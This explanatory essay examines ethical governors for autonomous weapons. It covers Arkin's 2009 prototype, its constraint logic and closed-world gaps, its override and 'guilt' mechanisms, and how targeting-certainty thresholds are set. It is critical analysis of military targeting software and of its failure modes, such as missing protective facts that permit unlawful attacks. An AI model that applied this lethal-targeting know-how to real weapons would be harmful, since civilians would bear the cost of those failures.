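# Ethical governors for autonomous weapons and how they represent the battlefield

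## What an ethical governor is for, and the law it is meant to apply

An ethical governor is a component of an autonomous weapon's control software that checks a proposed lethal action against explicit rules and permits, alters or blocks it. It sits between the part of the system that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. The rules come from the law of war and the orders for the mission. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the idea with colleagues from 2006 onward, with US Army funding, and had a prototype running in simulation by 2009.

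Before they shoot, soldiers have to consider whether the person in their sights is a lawful target, who else the shot might hit and what their orders allow. An autonomous weapon fires without a soldier to make these checks. Arkin proposed having software make some of them just before the weapon fires.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

Under US policy, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition comes from the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original directive in November 2012, and the Department of Defense replaced it in January 2023, the date the Congressional Research Service (2026) gives for the latest update. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 then gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update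 the directive again and required a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

The directive classifies a weapon by what the human does, regardless of the hardware. If an operator selects a truck on a screen and launches a missile that homes in on it, the missile is semi-autonomous because the operator chose the target. If the operator instead sends the missile to a valley to look for trucks of a certain type, the missile's software selects the truck, and the weapon is autonomous. It remains autonomous even if someone supervises it and can stop it, though the directive has a separate name for weapons supervised this way.

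Other governments have not agreed to this definition, and the Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have no agreed one. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) finds the term unsettled even as the Pentagon pushes to put AI in its weapons. Tan would update the American definitions rather than replace them. Bondar and Mande go further and argue that the definition should also cover the software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets to drones and determines when to strike, because this software can select and engage targets in the directive's sense. If a command system far from the drone has already chosen the target, a governor on board the drone runs its check after the most important decision has been made, and it may not have access to the information behind that decision.

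Weapons that meet the definition are in service. Some, such as the guns that protect warships from incoming missiles, are decades old. Once the crew switches these guns to automatic, they can detect, track and fire by themselves. The newer weapons are mostly drones, and it is hard to establish how much they do without a human. CSIS describes automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine. But Bondar and Mande write in one place that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

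US policy requires the commanders and operators of autonomous weapons to be able to exercise human judgment over the use of force, and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* restated both requirements in 2023. These duties fall on people. Arkin proposed building legal rules into the weapon itself, which the directive does not require.

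### The rules and the facts they depend on

The law of war consists of treaties and customs that states accept as binding. Many of the rules on attacks are in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their first Additional Protocol of 1977. The United States never ratified the Protocol but accepts much of it as custom. For a governor, the important difference between these rules is the kind of fact that decides whether an attack breaks them. A camera or radar can register some of these facts, but others concern a person's intentions, the legal status of a person or building, or the value of a military gain.

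Distinction is the legal duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A machine gunner may fire on soldiers unloading a mortar but not on the farmer in the next field. A tank, a warship or an active radar can largely be identified by its shape, heat and signals. Fighters without uniforms are much harder to identify. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting, so the attacker has to judge what the person is doing and why. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on combat as a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan to describe a child crouched by a roadside who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A camera might record nearly the same image in all four cases. Buildings raise a similar problem, since a school can become a military objective when troops store ammunition in it, even though its roof looks the same from the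 air. The Protocol adds that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, so the attacker needs to gauge how uncertain a best guess is.

Proportionality is the legal ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. A commander may accept some risk to a passing driver to destroy a rocket launcher that is about to fire, but may not bring down an occupied apartment block to kill one sentry. Sensors can count the people in an open street, and engineers can model how far a blast will reach. Military advantage is harder to measure. A bridge may be worth a great deal the night before an enemy division crosses it and almost nothing the day after, and a camera cannot detect the difference because it depends on both sides' plans. Deciding whether harm is excessive also requires weighing lives against military gain, and the treaty provides no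 common unit for comparing them.

The rules on precautions in attack require attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. A drone crew that sees a school bus stop beside the truck they are about to hit has to wait or break off. Much of this suits a machine fairly well, since software can delay a shot, switch to a smaller warhead or send the aircraft round for another look without impatience. But what is feasible depends on circumstances beyond the target, such as whether another aircraft is free and how much a delay would harm troops elsewhere.

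The law also protects people who are out of the fight. A rifleman who drops his weapon and raises his hands is no longer a lawful target, nor is one who lies unconscious. A camera can detect raised hands or a body that has stopped moving, but the legal test for surrender is whether the person has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, and a wounded soldier keeps protection only while refraining from hostile acts. A wounded man crawling toward a rifle may mean to use it, or may be trying to reach cover. His status can also change in the seconds between launch and impact, and an assessment made at launch will miss that change unless it is repeated.

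Rules of engagement are orders stating when and how forces may use force on a given mission. They can be stricter than the law but not looser. A patrol might have orders to fire no heavy weapons within 500 meters of a mosque, even at a lawful target. These are often the easiest rules for a governor to apply, because a headquarters can draft them in machine-readable terms such as coordinates, hours, weapon types and lists of approved targets. A staff officer who draws a zone on a map has made the legal judgment in advance, so the weapon only has to compare two positions. But US rules of engagement also allow force in self-defense against "hostile intent", a threat of imminent attack, and a soldier who applies that rule to the child by the road again has to guess the child's purpose.

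Applying nearly every rule therefore requires both what a sensor can register and what someone has to infer. How much must be inferred in a given attack depends a good deal on the setting. Against a warship in open water, there may be little left to infer once the radar return is clear. In a street full of rubble and people, very little of what matters legally is directly visible. Ramos draws the same contrast, accepting that autonomous weapons may work at sea or at high altitude but rejecting them for close combat on the ground.

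### Arkin's case for the governor

When Arkin began this work, armed robots were already in the field, with humans deciding when to fire. He expected militaries to hand over more and more of that decision as the machines improved, and he thought engineers should work out how to keep the machines within the law before that happened. The Army Research Office, which funds basic science for the US Army, paid for his research.

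Arkin argued that robots could break the law of war less often than soldiers do. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can program it to hold fire when in doubt and to risk damage while it takes a closer look. It does not act out of fear or a wish for revenge. It might also combine reports from more sensors than a person can follow. As evidence of how soldiers behave, Arkin cited a 2006 Army survey in which roughly one in ten soldiers and Marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants, and fewer than half agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect.

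Arkin's claim compares robots with soldiers, so an example of a robot shooting a civilian would not refute it, since soldiers do this too. Critics and supporters would both need to know how often soldiers and robots shoot civilians under similar conditions. The survey covers only soldiers, and mostly concerns attitudes and deliberate mistreatment. In 2006, no robot existed for which the rate could be measured.

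A reliable governor would help when a soldier, out of rage, fires on people he knows are civilians. But many wrongful shootings happen without anyone trying to break a rule. In August 2009, for example, Ramos's platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement through high-power scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. A governor that received the same three reports would have identified an enemy confirmed by several sources. It would have had no ground for blocking the shot unless it also had the correct positions of friendly troops.

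Ramos grants that software might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions between them. This supports machine assistance, but the software would have helped by providing better facts, not a better grasp of the rules. Ramos concludes that a human should make the decision to kill, using information from machines.

The name "governor" comes from the steam engine. James Watt fitted his engines with a pair of weights on a spinning shaft. When the engine ran too fast, the weights swung outward and closed the steam valve through a linkage. In Arkin's comparison, the software that generates the robot's behavior is the engine, and ethical limits take the place of the safe range of speeds. The analogy describes the component's position well, since it is added to a machine that would run without it and keeps that machine within bounds. The analogy is weaker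 on measurement, because the speed of the shaft moves Watt's weights directly, while software has to work out whether an attack is unlawful from a description of the scene that another part of the system supplies.

### The situation model

That description is the situation model, the facts about targets, people, places and the mission that the software holds when it applies its rules. In Arkin's prototype it consists of assertions, true-or-false statements such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is close to a medical facility". The software derives them from the robot's sensors, mission data such as maps and boundaries, and any available outside intelligence. A constraint is a machine-readable rule that either forbids or requires lethal force under stated conditions. One constraint in the prototype forbids an attack if the system has identified the target and the target is near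 a cultural landmark.

The governor has no other access to the battlefield. Suppose medics put up a tent this morning and nobody has added it to the map. The governor will treat the assertion about a medical facility as false, so the constraint will not apply and it will permit the attack, even though every step of its reasoning is correct. Adding more rules would not help, because the governor would apply them to the same faulty model.

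Even the harder parts of the law are easy to write as assertions, but writing an assertion does not show that the weapon can tell whether it is true. A programmer can add "target intends to surrender" to the list as quickly as "target is within the kill zone", and a constraint can refer to either one. The software can check the kill zone by comparing a position with a boundary, but before it can check for surrender, someone has to specify what combination of posture, movement and context should make the statement true, and how sure the system must be. The same goes for "expected harm is excessive".

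Supporters see the governor as a second check on force that starts no attacks itself but can stop or moderate those the rest of the weapon proposes, using rules a commander can read. Critics see it as a rule checker that needs inputs nobody knows how to supply, at least for the judgments about intention, status and value that make the law hard for people to apply. Arkin and his colleagues acknowledged a major assumption of their research, that a machine would be able to tell targets apart accurately in the confusion of battle and state how uncertain it was. They expected this to become possible and designed the governor to act on the information once it existed.

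## How the governor checks a proposed attack against rules and facts

Arkin built the 2009 prototype with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan at Georgia Tech. Dennis and Fisher note in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) that researchers generally credit the group with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. All tests of the prototype used a simulated unmanned aircraft in MissionLab, the laboratory's software for specifying and rehearsing robot missions. Each scenario supplied the information about the target in advance, as Dennis and Fisher point out, so the tests covered the governor's reasoning but not perception.

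### From proposal to permission

A check begins when the behavioral controller, the part of the robot that turns perceptions into actions, proposes an attack. For the demonstrations, Arkin's team set this controller to propose an attack on every enemy target the aircraft identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop. If a proposed attack is unlawful, the governor has to replace it with an acceptable alternative or with the "null response", which means doing nothing.

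One half of the governor describes the situation. Its evidence generator turns the proposed action, sensor readings and other incoming data into assertions and posts them on the evidence blackboard, a shared store that the other half reads.

The other half applies the rules. The constraint marshaller fetches the active constraints from memory and delivers them to the constraint interpreter, a small logic program written in Lisp. The interpreter matches the conditions in each constraint to the assertions on the blackboard and determines which constraints hold. If the proposal fails the check, the interpreter sends a message to the lethality permitter, the gate between the controller and the weapons. In the prototype, the aircraft then resumes its mission, and the governor reports the constraint that blocked the attack to the robot's planning system, so that the robot or a human commander can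 choose something else. If the proposal passes, a collateral damage estimator must still find an acceptable weapon and release point before the permitter allows the attack.

The interpreter never handles measurements. Before it runs, the evidence generator either converts a distance in meters to "near" or drops it. Someone has to decide how many meters count as near, and that threshold is in the evidence generator's code, outside the list of constraints that a commander might read.

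### The format of a constraint

Each constraint is a record with seven fields. The table gives the purpose of each field and its content in the prototype's rule on cultural property.

| Field | Purpose | Cultural-property constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Marks the rule as a prohibition or an obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Names the source of the rule | Laws of war |
| Active | Switches the rule on or off for a mission | Active |
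| Brief description | Gives the operator a short label | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | Gives the legal rule in words | Ban on attacking cultural property, such as buildings for religion, art or science |
| Classification | Groups rules so that the interpreter can take them in order | Absent from the published example |
| Logical form | States the condition that the interpreter evaluates | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

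The governor uses the descriptions to explain its decisions to the operator but does not reason with them, so the legal text affects the outcome only through the logical form that somebody wrote to represent it.

In this example, the legal text protects a building, but the logical form protects anyone standing near it. The constraint therefore forbids an attack on soldiers beside a museum, which the law allows if the army takes the required care. This translation prevents a lawful attack, but another could as easily permit an unlawful one. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, place responsibility for such choices on the person who writes the rules of engagement and on a second person who translates them into machine-readable form. They note that badly worded rules of engagement have already contributed to unlawful killings and to the deaths of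 soldiers.

The governor keeps its constraints in two databases. Long-term memory holds the law of war, which applies on every mission, and two people must approve any change to it. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. These rules can prohibit actions, such as firing outside a boundary. They are also the source of every obligation, because the law of war limits force but never requires a particular attack.

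The prototype wrote its conditions in propositional logic, which treats each statement as a single unit. "TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark" is one symbol that is either true or false, so the interpreter cannot work out from it which landmark is meant or how far away it is. Bans on heavy weapons within 500 meters and within 600 meters of a mosque would need separate symbols. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) call for first-order predicate logic, which can refer to objects and the relations between them. They saw no need for deontic logic, a richer system for reasoning about duties and permissions, because they thought the law and the rules of engagement set out fairly clearly what is required and what is forbidden.

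### The firing rule

The interpreter considers an attack only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has accepted responsibility. It then applies a rule that fits on one line:

Permit = D ∧ ¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₘ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ)

D means that the target is "sufficiently discriminated", that is, the system's confidence that it is an enemy target passes a threshold. F₁ to Fₘ are the conditions of the active prohibitions, and O₁ to Oₙ are those of the active obligations. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". One true prohibition blocks the attack, however many obligations are true. If every prohibition is false, the attack still requires at least one true obligation.

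The last requirement is stricter than the law. A soldier may fire on any lawful target that the orders allow, but the robot may fire only where its orders require it. An aircraft sent to destroy tanks would leave an enemy truck alone unless an obligation also covered trucks. Arkin and his colleagues wanted this partly to make responsibility clear, because every shot can be traced to an order that one person wrote and another accepted.

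Under this rule, the governor also lacks a soldier's freedom to decline a lawful shot because the moment seems wrong or because waiting might bring a surrender. It can hold fire only for a reason already in its constraints or damage calculation.

When a prohibition blocks an attack, the algorithm checks whether a previously identified target has surrendered or is wounded. If so, it changes the target's status to noncombatant and tells friendly forces to take the person prisoner. Otherwise it reports the problem and asks for a new plan. The algorithm checks for surrender only after a prohibition has blocked the attack. If no active prohibition covers surrender, or if nothing on the blackboard indicates that a target has surrendered, the firing rule treats a surrendering person like any other target.

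The main 2009 algorithm went straight from searching for a proportionate attack to "engage target", although the separate damage routine could already report that it had found no acceptable option. Arkin and colleagues later published a version that explicitly includes the missing branch, in which the robot holds fire if it cannot achieve proportionality.

### The cemetery scenario

In one test, the aircraft follows a set route through two kill zones, the only areas where its orders allow an attack. It carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs, and its authorized targets are groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks. At a cemetery in the first zone, it finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral, and the controller proposes an attack.

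The evidence generator posts assertions on the blackboard, and Arkin's team reported four of them:

- Target Within Killzone
- Target Is Discriminated
- Target In Proximity of a Cultural Landmark
- Target Is a Muster (a gathering of soldiers)

The team listed three prohibitions as relevant to the mission. The prohibition on attacks outside the mission boundaries evaluates to false because the target is inside a kill zone, and the prohibition on attacking hospitals evaluates to false because the only hospital is in the other zone. But both parts of the cultural-property condition are true, so that prohibition evaluates to true and the attack fails the check. The interpreter stops before evaluating the obligations. The lethality permitter blocks the attack, and the planning system receives the name of the violated constraint so it can inform the commander.

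The governor blocks the attack because its designers counted a cemetery as a cultural landmark. None of the four assertions mentions a funeral, a word that appears in the scenario description for human readers. The software represents only a group of soldiers near a landmark.

The scenario is loosely based on a real event, reported by the Associated Press on September 14, 2006, in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. Arkin and colleagues treat this decision as the correct answer, and their software reproduces it. But a system can match one decision for a reason that would not apply in a slightly different case.

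Suppose the same people hold the burial in an open field inside the same kill zone. The assertion about a landmark disappears and the other three remain, so no prohibition applies. The mission includes an obligation to fire on such targets, so the proposal passes the firing rule and goes to the damage estimator. If the perception system has labeled everyone present as an enemy soldier, the estimator has no civilians to count, and the aircraft attacks.

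An attack on a funeral attended only by fighters could be lawful, because the law of war does not protect fighters merely because they are burying a comrade. But relatives, children and a cleric often attend funerals, and the law protects all of them. A person who recognized a funeral would expect civilians and look again at each figure. The assertion "target is a muster" applies a single label to the whole group and does not indicate that civilians may be present.

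A programmer could add "target is attending a funeral" to the vocabulary, along with a prohibition that uses it. That would handle this case if some part of the system could recognize a funeral from the air, but weddings and queues for food would each need their own term and prohibition. The existing rule is also too broad, because its logical form has no exception for a cemetery that an enemy is using to fight. It would protect a mortar crew firing from among the graves.

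### When evidence is missing

The interpreter has only two values, true and false, with none for "unknown", so a medical tent missing from the map counts as absent. Computer scientists call this the closed-world assumption, which means that a system treats a statement as false unless it is listed as true. The assumption suits a battlefield less well than an airline timetable, where an unlisted flight does not exist.

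Arkin and colleagues use the same phrase for a more reassuring property, that people can characterize a robot's beliefs and perhaps inspect them. A governor can have both properties, so an investigator could read every assertion the robot held when it fired and find none about the hospital it hit.

The effect of a gap depends on where in the firing rule the missing fact belongs.

| Missing fact | Part of the rule | Effect |
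|---|---|---|
| Whether the target is an enemy | Discrimination | Blocks the attack |
| Whether an order covers the target | Obligations | Blocks the attack |
| Whether a hospital is nearby | Prohibitions | Removes an obstacle to the attack |
| Whether the target has surrendered | Prohibitions | Removes an obstacle to the attack |

Arkin argued for robots partly on the grounds that they could hold fire when in doubt. The firing rule makes the robot hold fire when it is unsure of the target's identity or its orders, but lets it fire when it is unsure about the surroundings or anything else that might protect the people in the area. The damage estimator provides a further check, but it too can count only the people and buildings the system has found.

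Adding conditions to a prohibition can make the problem worse. The cultural-property constraint joins two conditions with "AND", so both must be on the blackboard before it blocks anything. Adding a third condition to narrow the prohibition would also add a third fact that could be missing. Each condition added to an obligation, by contrast, makes the weapon less likely to fire.

Designers can partly fix this within the logic by adding a prohibition with the condition "NOT AreaSearchedForHospitals". Until someone asserts that a search took place, the part after "NOT" is false, so the whole condition is true and the governor blocks the attack. Someone still has to specify what counts as an adequate search and how soon it goes out of date. A search can also miss things, and a weapon that needed a fresh search for every kind of protected person and place might hardly ever fire in a town.

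### Checks without a memory

The evidence generator recomputes the blackboard's contents each time the controller sends the governor a proposal, so if an enemy truck pulls up beside a mapped hospital between checks, a new assertion appears and the prohibition takes effect. An error from a bad camera frame also need not carry over to the next check.

The governor keeps no record of its earlier findings. Its short-term memory, despite the name, stores rules, not observations. When a check depends on past events, another component must track those events and give the governor the result as a present fact.

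Arkin and colleagues took a second scenario from video of an Apache helicopter crew who fired on three men planting a roadside bomb. The crew killed two and wounded the third, and the pilot was then instructed to kill the wounded man. To protect this man, who had been a target seconds earlier, some part of the robot has to recognize the figure on the ground as the same person and mark him as now wounded. The algorithm refers to a "previously identified target", but the blackboard does not preserve previous identifications. If the man crawled behind the truck and out the other side, a tracking component that had lost him might present him as someone new.

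### Responsibility and overrides

The governor is part of a larger design that also includes a responsibility advisor, which runs before the mission. The advisor addresses the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon. Arkin and his colleagues thought designers could solve this problem by having people explicitly accept responsibility at every stage.

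The advisor takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and a server verifies them.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
3. The advisor presents the mission's obligations one at a time in plain language, with related cases from the news. The operator has to accept each one.
4. The advisor presents any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts these too.
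5. The operator types their name to take responsibility, and the advisor passes the constraints to the governor.

This leaves a clear record of who accepted which rules. The record is much less informative about facts, because the operator signs before the aircraft has observed anything. An operator who accepted the ban on attacking hospitals could still send out a weapon whose map omitted a hospital, and a typed name does not seem to settle whether that operator is to blame. Arkin and his colleagues themselves wrote that it would be naive to expect the advisor to resolve every problem of responsibility.

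In a similarly modest test of the advisor, an experimenter played an untrained user and logged on for two missions, one modeled on the cemetery and one on the Apache video. The partly finished software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. Further experiments would be needed to show whether such screens lead people to follow the law more closely.

The advisor also manages overrides. Permission to fire is a single true-or-false variable that the governor normally controls, and an override reverses its value.

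| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | Off | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | On | Weapon cannot fire |

The design makes it harder to force an attack than to stop one. One operator can stop an attack at once. To force an attack that the governor has blocked, two authorized people must each send a code, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must also read and check off every constraint the attack would violate, and the system notifies higher authorities. From then on, the robot counts as an extension of the soldier, who takes full responsibility.

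If engineers implement the table literally, an override meant to stop an attack can end up allowing it. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator switches on the override to stop it. A civilian then walks into view, and in the next cycle the governor changes its setting to "do not fire". The override is still on, so it now reverses that setting and the weapon can fire. To prevent this, engineers would have to make "stop" and "force" separate commands, or cancel the override whenever the governor's setting changed.

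Arkin and his colleagues doubted that an operator should be able to force an attack at all. They reasoned that without this option, the system could err only on the side of not firing. Removing it would prevent operators from deliberately setting the law aside, but the governor could still permit an unlawful attack because a protective fact is missing. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), written for the Army Research Office, summarizes a survey from the same project. In that survey, 59% of participants thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a well-educated American or Western European man in his 20s or 30s who already had a positive view of robots.

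### Restricting weapons after an error

The ethical adaptor works after the robot has fired. It maintains a number called "guilt" and disables weapons as the number rises, though Arkin and his colleagues did not suppose that the robot feels anything. Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots* explains that guilt can lead people to change their behavior constructively, and that the adaptor should likewise make a harmful event less likely to happen again.

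After each attack, the robot estimates the damage it actually caused, using its own sensors and reports from people on the ground. The adaptor compares this with the damage estimator's prediction. If the actual damage exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, guilt increases. Criticism from an operator can also raise it. The size of the increase comes from a formula that Arkin's team adapted from a psychological model:

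Guilt = a × (β − θ)

Here β measures how bad the event was, θ is a threshold for the individual robot, and a is a factor that shrinks as the mission becomes more important. To calculate β, the adaptor adds up four kinds of harm, each multiplied by a weight, and an adjustment from the operator. In the demonstration, each civilian death has a weight of 1. Civilian deaths beyond what the target's military importance allowed have a weight of 50 per level of excess, and excess damage to civilian buildings has a weight of 25. Any friendly casualty has infinite weight, which raises guilt to its maximum of 100. Arkin and colleagues chose these numbers arbitrarily, for illustration.

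In their example, a robot helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. Ground forces then discover that two civilians have died, and the robot detects heavy damage to a nearby building. The mission is of medium importance, so a is 0.75, and the published calculation leaves out θ and the operator's adjustment:

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This exceeds the limit for bombs, and the adaptor disables them. The helicopter attacks its next target with a Hellfire missile and again kills more civilians than predicted. Guilt reaches 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon until an operator overrides it or a review takes place after the mission. Until then the helicopter can continue as a scout.

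The deaths account for only 1.5 of the 57.75 points. Nearly all the rest comes from harm beyond what the robot predicted and the target's importance allowed. With these weights, the adaptor mainly penalizes bad predictions, and two deaths within those limits would have added very little. On a mission of high importance, a falls to 0.5 and the same strike adds 38.5 points, so disarming the robot completely would take three such strikes instead of two.

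The adaptor gives the weapon a kind of memory in the form of a single number, guilt, which never falls during a mission unless an operator intervenes. This number can reduce the force available for the next attack, but it does not record whether the last one went wrong because of a bad map, a mistaken identification or a faulty estimate of the blast. Guilt also depends on which deaths the robot records. In the example, people on the ground found the dead. If nobody had been there and the bodies had lain under a roof, the robot might have recorded no deaths, and its guilt would have risen less.

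Arkin and his colleagues argued that the adaptor was better than nothing because it can only make the robot less destructive as errors accumulate. They also planned a review after each mission that could trace the causes of an error and turn them into new prohibitions, but they had not built it.

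## How certain the system must be about a target

In the firing rule, D is true when the system is confident enough that the target is an enemy. Sensors rarely provide enough information to be certain. For example, a thermal camera may register a warm, blurred shape, and the software has to estimate whether it is a soldier, a shepherd or a cow.

In Arkin's design, the perception system attaches a pair, (p, λ), to each relevant thing it detects. The first value, p, is a perceptual class, such as "combatant" or "noncombatant", and λ (lambda) is the certainty value, the system's confidence that the class is correct. Before the mission, people set a threshold, τ (tau), for each class. If τ for combatants is 0.95, a figure classified as a combatant meets the threshold with a λ of 0.96 but not with 0.94.

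The blackboard then records the assertion "Target Is Discriminated" without the value of λ. The assertion is the same whether λ was 0.96 or 0.999, so the interpreter cannot require more certainty for a shot into a market than for one into open desert.

The usefulness of a high λ also depends on the class it refers to. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, suggests that a robot might identify enemy troops by looking for a human-sized heat signature within half a meter of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. The British campaign group Article 36 objects that holding a firearm would not be enough to make someone a valid target, even combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, describe someone carrying a weapon toward an insurgent camp who may be armed only for protection in a lawless area. Software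 could calculate a 99% probability that this person is armed and still have little evidence of whether he belongs to the group.

### How new evidence changes λ

Arkin's team did not specify how the system would revise λ as new reports arrived, writing only that the method was "likely probabilistic". The standard probabilistic method is Bayesian updating. It multiplies the odds that a person is a fighter before a reading by a likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which fighters produce that reading divided by the rate at which civilians do.

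Suppose fighters and civilians are equally common on a road, so the odds that a person there is a fighter start at 1 to 1. A radar reading occurs with 60% of fighters and 20% of civilians, a ratio of 3. This reading raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A second reading with a ratio of 4 raises them to 12 to 1, or about 92%. The ratios can be multiplied only if the readings are independent, because two reports that trace back to one sensor would count the same evidence twice.

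Bayesian updating produces a single number, which can hide the difference between conflicting evidence and no evidence. A system that starts at 50% will stay there if smoke blocks its view. It will also stay there if it clearly sees a man with an army jacket and a shovel, and the two clues cancel out.

Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting the system assign part of its confidence to "fighter or civilian" without dividing that part between the two. When smoke hides the target, the system assigns all its confidence to "fighter or civilian", so the support for "fighter" is 0. For the man in the jacket, it assigns 0.5 to "fighter" and 0.5 to "civilian". A governor could use this difference to decide whether to wait for the smoke to clear or look for a new kind of clue.

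The theory's usual rule for combining sources can produce badly wrong results when the sources disagree. If one sensor assigns 0.99 to "tank" and 0.01 to "bus", and another assigns 0.99 to "ambulance" and 0.01 to "bus", the rule assigns 1, or complete certainty, to "bus".

### Deriving a threshold from the stakes

However the system computes λ, someone has to choose τ. One way is to compare what a correct attack would gain with what a mistaken one would cost. Let B be the benefit of attacking a real enemy and H the harm of attacking a civilian by mistake, and suppose that λ is the true probability that the target is an enemy. Attacking is better than holding fire only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

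λ × B > (1 − λ) × H

Solving for λ gives the threshold:

τ = H / (H + B)

If a mistaken attack is 19 times as bad as a correct one is good, τ is 19/20, or 0.95. If it is 99 times as bad, τ is 0.99. Raising τ from 0.95 to 0.99 therefore means giving about five times as much weight to the harm of a mistaken attack.

Schmitt and Schauss, both military lawyers, arrive at nearly the same inequality. They compare the value of the attacker's desired effect times the chance of achieving it with the harm from a misidentification times the chance of causing it. They then split the chance of success into three parts: that the identification is right, that the weapon kills or damages the target, and that this produces the desired effect. When the target is a person, the weapon is about as likely to kill them whether they are a civilian or a fighter, so the second part appears on both sides and cancels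 out. The third part remains and reduces B. Suppose H is 19 times the value of disrupting the enemy's command, but killing the commander has an even chance of disrupting it because a deputy may take over. B is then half as large, and τ rises from 0.95 to about 0.974.

The formula can also give very low thresholds. If B is four times H, τ is 0.2, and the weapon could fire at someone who is probably a civilian. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, challenges letting the required certainty vary with the balance of military and humanitarian considerations. As Schmitt and Schauss summarize the argument, a soldier must at minimum reasonably believe that the target is a combatant, however valuable the target might be. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises steeply as the target's value falls, because Haque considers killing an innocent person worse than failing to stop a dangerous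 person who may kill one. A soldier who sees three armed men posing no immediate threat should attack only if "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents, but could act on a weaker belief if the men seemed about to attack a much larger group.

*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replaces Haque's minimum with a preponderance of the evidence, which lawyers usually take to mean more likely than not. A governor could easily apply this minimum by using 0.5 whenever the formula gives a lower threshold.

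### Who sets H and B

Whoever sets τ also sets the ratio of H to B, knowingly or not. In Arkin's design, τ is set before the operation, separately for each perceptual class. A single threshold for "combatant" would apply to both a general and a cook, although killing the general may bring a far greater military advantage. The threshold would also stay the same if the cook started shooting at friendly troops.

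Schmitt and Schauss warn against using their formulas mechanically. They think it is impossible to express the value of an attack's effect mathematically, though competent commanders generally have a sense of how much a target matters. That sense may be enough for a commander deciding on one attack, but a governor must be given a number in advance. The commander who supplies the number is under pressure to complete the mission, and the civilians who would suffer from a mistake have no say in choosing it.

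*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes that software calculate weights of this kind when no human is available to supply them. The method runs many simulated situations and bases each attribute's weight on how much its scores vary. In the paper's example, the simulation data alone give force protection a weight of 0.54 and proportionality 0.46. Adding an expert's prior estimates changes the weights to 0.07 and 0.93, which reverses the ranking of the two scenarios being compared. The paper suggests that an autonomous weapon could use the same approach when deciding whether to fire.

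Akay and colleagues reason that casualties should receive less weight if they are high in every scenario, because they then do little to distinguish the options. That makes sense for choosing among attacks when one of them has to go ahead, but it is a serious drawback when deciding whether to attack at all, because the deaths still matter even if every available attack would cause them.

### Why the same reading can mean 95% or 28%

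The formula for τ works only if λ is the true probability that the target is an enemy. That probability depends on the base rate, the share of fighters among the people the system observes. Suppose the system flags 95% of fighters and mistakenly flags 5% of civilians. The table shows what happens when it observes 1,000 people in three places.

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a fighter |
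|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (one in two) | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 (one in ten) | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 20 (one in fifty) | 19 | 49 | 28% |

The sensor and the software are the same in every row. If engineers developed the system with equal numbers of fighters and civilians, it would report 95% in all three places, and with τ at 0.95 it would treat every flagged person as a target. Most of the people flagged in the third place would be civilians. Many classifiers overstate their confidence, but this problem would arise even with one that did not.

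Correcting λ requires an estimate of the base rate, but nobody has a count of the fighters in a contested town. Their share of the population can differ from one street to the next and change overnight. If the estimate is too high, weak evidence produces too much certainty. For example, if planners assume that nine in ten people in a valley are fighters, the same flag yields a certainty of more than 99%, and the system starts with a 90% certainty that a person it has not examined is a fighter.

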